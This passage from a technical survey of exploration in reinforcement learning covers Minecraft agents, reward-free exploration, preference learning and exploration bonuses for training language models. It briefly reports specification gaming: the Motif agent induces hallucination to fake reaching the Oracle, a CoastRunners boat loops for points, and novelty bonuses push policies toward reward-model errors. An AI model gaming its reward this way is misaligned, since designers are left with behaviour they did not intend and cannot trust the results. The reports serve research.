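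These percentages measure something easier than the competition did, because Ryu and colleagues replaced the human judges with fixed criteria to make the comparison objective. A waterfall counts if the agent places the water and ends the episode facing it, even if the waterfall isn't beautiful. On the house task, GoUp's 91% looks close to human performance, but the judges in 2022 gave it a score of 1.11, compared with 2.28 and 2.34 for the two people. The success rate evidently leaves out much of what the judges cared about.

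Other current Minecraft tests avoid the problem by using goals a program can check. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks, such as collecting at least one oak log, and even its shelter task has a fixed rule about structure and lighting. High scores on such tests are weak evidence that an agent could build a house that fits its village.

Exploration helps the agent in Mirror learn new actions. When the agent has never mined a block, the video model keeps generating the same next step until the noise happens to produce the right action, which the agent can then learn. Ryu and colleagues tested this guided practice on ten short tasks with written instructions. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with controls learned through guided practice, compared with 42% with controls learned from random movement. Guided practice raised the success rate for chopping down a tree from 0% to 100%. Random movement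 was better for entering a cave (90% against 50%), which takes little more than walking.

### Exploring before anyone names the goal

An agent can also explore before it receives its goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) prove how much exploration is enough. The agent first acts without any reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recordings alone.

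As before, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. H now stands for the number of steps in an episode, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs about

H⁵S²A/ε²

episodes. With high probability, the recordings are then sufficient to find an ε-optimal policy for any reward function, and for as many of them as the designer likes. Nobody has to collect more data when the designer changes the reward.

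The algorithm turns each state into a temporary goal:

1. For every state and time step, give a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. Train a set of policies to reach it.
2. Pick one of all these policies at random, play an episode and record it. Repeat many times.
3. Estimate from the recordings how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with those estimates.

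The algorithm can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because missing them hardly changes the expected return under any reward. With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it can ignore a state if even the best policy for reaching it gets there less than about once in 800,000 episodes.

Jin and colleagues prove that any method that prepares for every goal needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes, compared with SAH²/ε² when the reward is known in advance. With 100 states, that is 100 times as many. Roughly speaking, a designer would then do better to learn each reward function separately if they expect to try only three, and to explore once if they expect to try several hundred.

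The formula also understates the full bound at ordinary levels of accuracy. The full bound has a second term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, which is smaller than the first only when ε is below about 1/(S²H²), or one in four million with 100 states and 20 steps.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach beyond small tables, to environments that a linear model can describe. In the first phase, its agent trains on an exploration reward alone, as a purely curious agent does, but the method comes with a proof. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) studies the same problem on the practical grounds that designers often revise a hand-written reward several times before the agent does what they want.

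None of this contradicts the 1/K limit. The agent in the room can learn how to reach all four buttons, then press the right one once somebody tells it which one that is. In a BASALT task, specifying the goal is the hard part, because the second phase needs a reward function and nobody knows how to write one for a beautiful waterfall.

### Better questions for the teacher

People who can't write a reward function can often say which of two attempts is better. In preference-based learning, the agent shows a teacher pairs of short clips and trains a reward model r̂ on the answers. The model assumes that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0 with probability

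exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₀))

where R₁ and R₀ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. If they are equal, it is 0.5.

An untrained agent is a poor subject for such questions. Both clips show it twitching near the start, and the teacher has no good reason to prefer either. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before asking anything. For this first stage the bonus is

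i = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest state to s among those the agent has stored. The bonus is large in places unlike any the agent has been, so it learns to move around and produce varied clips. The teacher then starts comparing them. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for all the agent's past experience, so old data stays useful.

Lee and colleagues report that this exploration stage substantially increased what the agent learned from each question, and that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. With a person giving feedback during training, the agent also learned behaviours that are hard to describe with an ordinary reward.

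RUNE (Reward Uncertainty for Exploration) continues exploring after the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same answers and combine them as

r = mean of the three predictions + β × their standard deviation

If the three models predict 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for some action, the mean is 0.4 and the bonus is 0.28β. If they all predict 0.4, there is no bonus. The agent therefore explores where the teacher's wishes are still unclear, even if it has been there many times. β shrinks during training so that the agent gradually relies more on the learned reward.

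The models learn from the teacher, so this bonus contains information about the goal, and the 1/K argument doesn't apply to it. Before the teacher's first answer, the models disagree only because they started with different random weights.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per setting:

| Task | Questions | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
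| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

RUNE did at least as well as PEBBLE in every row, and Liang and colleagues report larger gains from it than from curiosity or the state-distance bonus. But some differences depend on very few runs. PEBBLE's 0.80 on sweeping with 10,000 questions has a standard deviation of 0.4, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

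The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and never made mistakes or got tired. People are much slower. The BASALT judges of 2022 spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, more than five minutes each, though that included answering detailed questions and writing down their reasons. At that pace, the ten hours of feedback that finalists could use would allow about 110 comparisons across all four tasks. Judging short clips would be quicker, but even at ten seconds per comparison, ten hours would allow only 3,600.

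### Language models as judges

Those costs are a reason to ask a language model instead. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this in *Motif*, using the dungeon game NetHack. They had a language model choose the more promising message from pairs of short game messages, then trained a reward model on its choices. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself.

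This result is consistent with the 1/K argument, even though no person judged the agent's play. The argument assumes that all goals are equally likely, and that assumption fails here because the language model was trained on human writing, in which people discuss what is worth doing in games like this one. The model can therefore be used to make a good guess at what a designer probably wants. Two designers who want different things but give the model the same prompt still get the same agent, and if their goals are incompatible, it will disappoint at least one of them. To get different agents, they have to describe what they want in their prompts.

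In *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a person writes the goal, and a model that can interpret images uses it to compare what the agent sees at different times. This saves people from comparing thousands of images themselves. The model's answers train one reward model that scores single images and another that evaluates the agent's progress from one image to the next. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind on control tasks, robot manipulation and Minecraft.

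An agent can also fail to achieve a written goal in the way its designer intended. In one *Motif* experiment, the agent also received a task reward for reaching a character called the Oracle. It learned to make its character hallucinate so that another creature looked like the Oracle, which triggered the reward. The instruction-following models in Ryu and colleagues' comparison had a description of the waterfall task but never completed it.

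Ryu and colleagues also found a model's knowledge too limited when they prepared Mirror for a longer task, finding diamonds. They used a model of about 8 billion parameters to describe the training videos, but it lacked the Minecraft knowledge to do this unaided. So they used logs of what the human players had done to pick out important moments and mark where each stage ended. They expect stronger models to make the logs unnecessary.

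## Exploration bonuses in training language models

Developers can train language models on mathematics and programming without asking people to judge each attempt, because a program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing in the task resembles a death, because the model can continue after a wrong step and correct it.

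This reward would be too sparse for an agent starting from nothing to learn from. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, a random policy would write one particular 1,000-token answer once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is the corridor problem on a far larger scale. After pretraining on human text, a model may solve a hard problem once in ten or a hundred attempts, even before any reinforcement learning.

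The most common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer the score

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is right, it scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 10% of the time produces at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight, but one that is right 0.1% of the time does so in only 0.8%. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls exploration a key bottleneck, since the model can learn only from answers it has sampled.

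When every answer in a group is wrong, a bonus gives the answers different rewards, so the model can learn from the group again. But it then learns only from novelty. If the bonus is added before the division by the standard deviation, its size has no effect either. For example, when half the answers get a bonus of 0.01 and half get none, their scores are +1 and −1. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding its bonus after the division.

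Partial credit also creates differences within a group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. A reward for exact matches alone did worse than two rewards that gave partial credit, even when performance was measured by exact matches.

### The KL penalty and its optimal policy

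Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting policy, called the reference policy. In this literature β usually stands for the weight of that penalty, so c will stand for the weight of the bonus. The model maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over such answers. It is zero when the two policies are the same and never negative.

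The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Put both terms into one average: J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y)/(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].
2. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, whose probabilities add up to 1.
3. Substitute it: J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*.

The optimal policy is therefore proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, a right answer's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is plenty for an answer the reference model gives occasionally and too little for one it almost never gives:

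| Reference model's chance of a right answer | Best policy's chance, β = 0.1 | Best policy's chance, β = 0.001 | Average attempts before the first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | nearly 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | nearly 100% | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | nearly 100% | 1 billion |

A policy that becomes certain of an answer with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β·log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million answer and β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, more than the reward of 1. The penalty can outweigh the gain, as it can on the route to a distant treasure in a game, but here the best policy really does stay mostly with the wrong answers.

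With a bonus i(y), the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) + c·i(y))/β). Suppose the reference model gives familiar wrong answers 90% of the time, unfamiliar wrong ones nearly 10%, and the right one, also unfamiliar, once in a million. Until the model finds the right answer, only the bonus can change its behaviour. With β = 0.1, a bonus worth 0.5 on every unfamiliar answer multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148. The model then gives unfamiliar answers 94% of the time, but the right one still only about once in 106,000 attempts. No uniform bonus, however large, can raise that rate above once in 100,000, because it raises the unfamiliar wrong answers by the same factor. To raise the rate further, the bonus has to shrink for each wrong answer as the model tries it.

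In recent work β is often very small or zero, so the main difficulty is finding the answer. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use β = 0.001. With their settings for one training set, the model makes about 370 attempts at each question over all of training. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success throughout, the model would find the answer 0.04% of the time. Song and colleagues also note that the usual GRPO code doesn't follow the exact gradient of the penalised objective, so trained models may not match the formula closely.

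### Success on one attempt and success within many

Researchers measure a model's results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Suppose a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A second model that solves each problem on 10% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@64 of 99.9%.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a student who asks one question, and pass@64 for a programmer who can run tests on 64 candidate programs. Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@64 if it concentrates a model's output on the answers it already gives most often, so that it stops producing others.

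Song and colleagues found this loss of variety during training itself. They compared the attempts a model made at its training questions during GRPO with the same number of attempts from the untrained model. The model trained with GRPO solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had never solved. It had received no reward on those questions, but becoming more certain on solved questions had made it more certain on them too.

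### Counting final answers

Long chains of reasoning, like screen images in a game, almost never repeat exactly, so Song and colleagues count only the final answer. The models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, even over many attempts, so the table of counts stays small. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x.

This plain count bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suggest that repeated visits to wrong answers explain the inconsistent test results. In a game with random outcomes, an agent may need to try an action many times to learn its value. But a wrong answer to a given question is always wrong, so a language model needs to visit it only once.

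Their better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus on its first three visits, zero on the fourth and a negative one after that. Another version ignores history and penalises answers that repeat within the current group. The table gives final results on competition mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base after training on 3,840 problems. Each figure is the average of three runs.

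| Training | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Part of Llama's gain comes from avoiding a late decline. GRPO's best checkpoint had a pass@32 of 47.4%, compared with 44.8% for the count bonus minus a constant.

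The results also distinguish finding a right answer from keeping answers varied, two aims that games rarely separate. A bonus based on counts over the whole of training helps the model find a right answer, but the model can then end up giving that answer every time. A penalty for repeats keeps the answers varied, but a model could avoid the penalty by cycling through the same eight wrong answers forever. In these experiments, the count-based bonus did better on pass@1 and the repeat penalty did better on pass@32.

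A model rewarded for rare final answers could earn the bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing an unusual number. Song and colleagues prevent this by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning changes.

### Comparing hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's own internal activity. They average the last layer's output over all the tokens of an answer to get a vector h. The bonus is

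i = hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + the sum of h_j·h_jᵀ over the comparison answers

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. If the vectors have length 1, λ is 1 and the same vector has come up n times before, the bonus is 1/(1 + n), so repeats reduce it, as they do a count bonus. Partly similar answers get a bonus in between. After one earlier answer, a completely different answer gets 1, an identical one gets 0.5, and one whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the earlier answer's vector gets 0.68.

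Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They drew a large pool of answers from a fixed model and used the bonus to choose which ones to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The gains were largest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states distinguish less well between different answers. The bonus also failed on answers drawn at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel but are no more likely to be correct.

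The hidden-state bonus, which compared each answer only with others in the same batch, was added to GRPO's reward to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. A simpler method that gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers did slightly better up to about 64 attempts, and the hidden-state bonus did better beyond that.

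### Perplexity and disagreement

Basing an exploration bonus on a single vector for the whole answer doesn't always work. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried a count bonus that sorts these vectors into cells and counts visits to each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished them.

The alternative, called a perplexity bonus, is the average of −log π over the answer's tokens, which is large when the model assigned its own answer a low probability. The total reward is therefore highest for right answers that were unlikely and lowest for wrong answers that the model assigned a high probability.

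An unlimited bonus could give a strange wrong answer a higher total reward than a plain right one. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward's size. If a wrong answer earns −1 and the cap is a third, a wrong answer can earn at most −0.67 with the bonus.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 17,000 competition problems. The bonus raised GRPO's average over four test sets from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. A second bonus, based on disagreement between several value estimates, raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 estimates but made almost no difference with two.

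These gains are small. The average score on each year's AIME rose by 2.5 points, less than one problem out of 30, and the published table doesn't include the spread between runs. The gain also depended on how the bonus's weight changed during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as GRPO's. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then cut it abruptly.

### Separate explorers in 2026

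In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) argue that a novelty bonus is riskier for a language model than for a game-playing agent. A language model can forget much of what it knows without losing any reward on mathematics problems, so the reward provides no signal for detecting or repairing the damage.

Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), keeps the bonus away from the final model:

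1. Copy the current model to make one or more explorers, and train them with an RND bonus computed on hidden states.
2. Keep only answers that are right, finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. From these, take the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in all.
3. Train the original model to imitate these answers, then train it further on correctness alone.
4. Repeat with the improved model and new problems.

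The comparison uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averages five mathematics test sets:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 / pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
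| ExpDis | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The direct bonus made the answers more varied but lowered every figure slightly. It also left the model modestly below its starting level on tests of general abilities. Dai and colleagues, however, report gains from a direct bonus. Their model started at 9.2% on their tests, so it had less to lose than a model starting at 61%. They also gradually reduced the bonus, while Punjwani and Goldblum kept its weight fixed.

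The benefit of ExpDis depends on more than novelty. On AIME 2024, a single round with Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. Removing either the filter or the final stage of reinforcement learning lowered the score to 49.8%. Two other kinds of novelty bonus worked nearly as well as RND.

The explorers get the bonus only for right answers, because a bonus on every answer made training unstable and rewarded "novel garbage". A group of all-wrong answers therefore still gives an explorer no signal about how to improve. The method collects different ways of solving problems that the explorers can already sometimes solve, and any progress on other problems has to come from what they learn on these.

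ExTra, from Hu and colleagues, also gives its bonus to varied right answers. For unsolved problems, it also picks promising partial answers and lets the model continue from there, which is closer to Go-Explore. On six mathematics test sets, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 by about 5 points and its pass@16 by about 7 compared with GRPO. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, leave the total credit for each question roughly unchanged and shift it between answers according to how unlikely they were and how often the model solves the question. They report that the trained models solve a wider range of problems.

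### New solutions or sharper old ones?

The strongest evidence that ordinary RLVR only sharpens existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with their untrained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at 128 attempts.

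Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model solved almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. On two of those problems, the untrained model was already fairly likely to give the trained model's answers. Lost randomness didn't fully explain the gap between the models, because raising the trained model's temperature didn't close it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so keeping the model close to the reference policy didn't preserve the range of problems it could solve.

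With many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern also held for programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

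Tuyls and colleagues found that their bonus preserved or improved pass@k even at large k, where plain GRPO fell below the untrained model. Training with the bonus also produced answers that were less likely under the untrained model, whereas GRPO's were more likely. This is evidence against pure sharpening, although an answer can be unlikely because it is badly written rather than original.

ExpDis raised pass@64 above the untrained model's by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. Even DAPO alone raised it slightly. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models sometimes overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts. Punjwani and Goldblum also cite studies in which much longer training widened the set of problems models could solve and in which models learned new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize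 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also take a model beyond its base model.

Song and colleagues tried the problems that the untrained model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Llama solved more of them during training with a bonus than with GRPO, but none of the methods meaningfully improved test results. Failing 512 times doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 512 about 60% of the time.

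Much of the dispute depends on what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a critic can say that the answer was already there. Suppose training raises a solution's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The solution would look new in a test with 256 attempts, because the untrained model would produce it in only 2.5% of such tests. With 100,000 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly produce it, and the same training would look like sharpening. Either way, the training makes a real difference to a user limited to 256 attempts.

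Yue and colleagues found that one kind of training, imitating a stronger model's answers, clearly widened a model's range. The trained model beat its untrained version at every number of attempts. ExpDis also uses imitation, but its explorers start from the same model as the student, so any new solutions must come from the explorers' own search.

### Choosing which answers people judge

For tasks such as writing a considerate reply, no program can check the answer. Developers instead train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, using the same formula as in preference-based learning for robots. Exploration then determines which answers people compare.

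Suppose a model answers a certain kind of request in its usual style 99.9% of the time and in a better style 0.1% of the time. If people compare random pairs of its answers, only about one pair in 500 contains both styles. If the better style appeared once in a million answers, only about one pair in 500,000 would. The reward model can't learn that people prefer the better style if they never see it.

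The optimal policy for the KL penalty gives a neat way to use such comparisons. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when people compare two answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this cancellation to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With β = 0.1, a model that has doubled one answer's probability and halved another's implicitly predicts that people prefer the first 53.5% of the time.

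*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds exploration to this method through what it calls implicit optimism. An optimistic learner favours answers that could still turn out to be good given the comparisons so far, so people get to judge them. The paper describes its algorithm as the first practical one for online exploration in this setting that provably uses samples efficiently, even when the policy is a general function such as a neural network rather than a table. The proof requires each action to have a fixed result, which is true of text generation because adding a token to a given text always produces the same new text.

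Exploration is more dangerous when the reward is a learned estimate, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those people have judged, and a novelty bonus is largest on the same answers. Suppose a reward model scores a familiar good answer at 0.7 and mistakenly scores a strange bad one at 0.8, and the reference model gives the bad answer a thousandth as often as the good one. With β = 0.1 and only these two answers to choose from, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 0.3% of the time. Adding a novelty bonus of 0.5 to the bad answer raises that to 29%.

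If people judge the strange answer next, the mistake is useful because their comparison corrects the reward model. But if the reward model stays fixed, the bonus just leads the language model to the reward model's errors. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) gives related evidence from agents whose reward came from a model that matches images to instructions. Mistakenly rewarding failures lowered the agents' final scores more than withholding reward from successes. Tuyls and colleagues leave open the problem of how to explore without verifiable rewards while avoiding this kind of exploitation.

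### Random and wrong rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random or wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math models rose substantially under such rewards. Other model families often gained nothing.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three of these rewards. The random one gives each answer 1 or 0 on a coin toss. The inverted one gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards the model for matching a wrong answer that it often gives.

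A reward decided by a coin toss is unrelated to the answer, so on average it makes no answer more or less likely. Any systematic change must come from another part of the training method, possibly clipping. GRPO and PPO often make several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has grown by about 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore gain only about 0.2 percentage points when its answer is rewarded, while a token at 90% can't reach the limit because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. As a result, random rewards can raise the probability of common tokens more than that of rare ones, making the model more certain of what it already tends to write.

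Whether greater certainty raises the score depends on the model. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, greater certainty moves it towards the right answer. If its most likely answer is wrong, greater certainty lowers the score. A model family whose most likely answers are mostly right, whether through skill or because it has seen the questions before, would therefore gain from random rewards, while another would not. The effect of inverted rewards is harder to explain this way, because they directly discourage right answers.

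Later papers disagree about how much memorisation explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to data contamination, meaning that the models' training data included test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the gains to particular layers of the network, where it argues that training activates memorised shortcuts. However, it treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes its conclusion that the gains come from memorisation.

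*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It finds that with random rewards and clipping, the updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also warns that a model can become very certain of poor solutions, so greater certainty can't replace a real reward.

Most of the evidence for exploration bonuses comes from Qwen models on mathematics problems, where some gains might have occurred with any reward. The better studies rule out such gains by comparing the same training with and without a bonus. But a bonus also changes how varied the output is, so a two-point improvement could come from that change in variety rather than from finding anything new. The gains on Llama and Ministral are stronger evidence than another two-point gain on Qwen would be.

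## What this means for designing benchmarks

Suppose a researcher hides the score of *Breakout* from an agent and trains it on people's comparisons of its play. The agent learns to return the ball and breaks most of the wall. It may have learned this from the comparisons, or it may have learned only to prolong the game, as agents trained only on curiosity do without any feedback. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on comparisons can teach an agent what people want.

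Few tasks are good benchmarks for both learning from people and exploration. The environment should not reveal the goal when a benchmark tests learning from people, but it can signal success when the benchmark tests exploration, as long as the agent is unlikely to succeed by accident.

### Why Atari and MuJoCo give the goal away

Researchers often test a method for learning from people by hiding a benchmark's reward, training the agent on human or simulated feedback, and measuring how much of the hidden reward it earns. Shah and colleagues, the organisers of BASALT, argue that Atari and MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper, are poor choices for this. The designers of these environments wanted them to be hard for ordinary reinforcement learning, but an environment can be hard in that way and still make it clear what the agent should do. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly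 dies or gets stuck, so any incentive to stay alive or see new things also encourages good play. For MuJoCo, they cite the Hopper agent that got about a third of the expert's score from a constant reward.

They also write that purely curious agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward in Atari", but the measured results support a weaker claim. Curious agents beat random play in three-quarters of Burda and colleagues' Atari games. Matusch and colleagues found that curious agents did better than a score-trained agent in *Breakout* but far worse in *Seaquest*.

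The criticism still holds in this weaker form, because a feedback method that beats random play may have learned nothing from people. Its score is better evidence of learning from feedback in some games than in others. For example, matching a score-trained agent would be weak evidence in *Breakout* but much better evidence in *Seaquest*.

The hidden score may also be a poor measure of what people want. Shah and colleagues mention an agent in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* that circled forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. An agent that learned from people to finish the race could score lower and look like a failure.

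### Hiding the clues

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already removed some of these clues. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot tasks from comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. The experimenters changed the tasks in four ways:

1. In Atari games, they hid life losses and the ends of episodes. The game still reset, but the agent treated all its play as one continuous episode.
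2. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode. A penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions took its place.
3. The agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons, like the rest of the reward. When a program answered in place of people, it also penalised the end of an episode in every Atari game except *Pong*.
4. They removed the robots' penalty for large torques, because a person watching a clip can't see torque.

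Fixed-length episodes remove the incentive to survive that a constant reward otherwise creates. If an untrained reward model gives 0.69 at every step, a robot receives a total reward of 690 over 1,000 steps whether it falls at step 20 or stays up. But an untrained robot that falls at step 20 spends the other 980 steps on the ground, where it gets little practice at walking.

Resets are still a clue in the Atari version, because an agent with a novelty bonus has a reason to avoid them even without a termination signal. Methods that explore for novelty before asking people anything, such as PEBBLE, therefore need a baseline that explores the same way but receives no answers.

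With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues' agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results varied more across seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent trained on human feedback outscored the one trained on the true reward in the driving game *Enduro*, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it failed to clear the first level of *Q\*bert*. The main results compare human feedback, simulated feedback and the true reward, but don't include an agent that received no feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of each Atari score the comparisons produced.

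In *Pong*, when the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, the agent sometimes avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long rallies. Curiosity-driven agents also learn to rally, so long rallies alone don't show that an agent has learned to win from human feedback.

A test with no score gave better evidence. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright. The environment doesn't specifically encourage backflips, so survival and novelty are unlikely explanations. But the evidence is a video, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

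### Training without the real reward

A reward-free baseline measures the clues that remain. It keeps the algorithm, the environment and the amount of training the same and replaces only the reward. Different replacements detect different clues:

| What replaces the reward | What a good score would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Zero at every step | The algorithm's defaults or its training data already lead to good play |
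| A positive constant | Staying alive is much of the task |
| A negative constant | Ending the episode quickly is much of the task |
| Random numbers | The training method helps for reasons unrelated to the reward, as in some language models |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | The agent hardly uses the reward |
| An exploration bonus | Novelty lies along the route to the goal |

Random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so in a task that can end early they also reward survival. Centring the rewards on zero separates the effect of randomness from the effect of rewarding survival.

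One way to use the baseline is to put it at the bottom of the scale:

adjusted score = (S − S₀)/(S_E − S₀)

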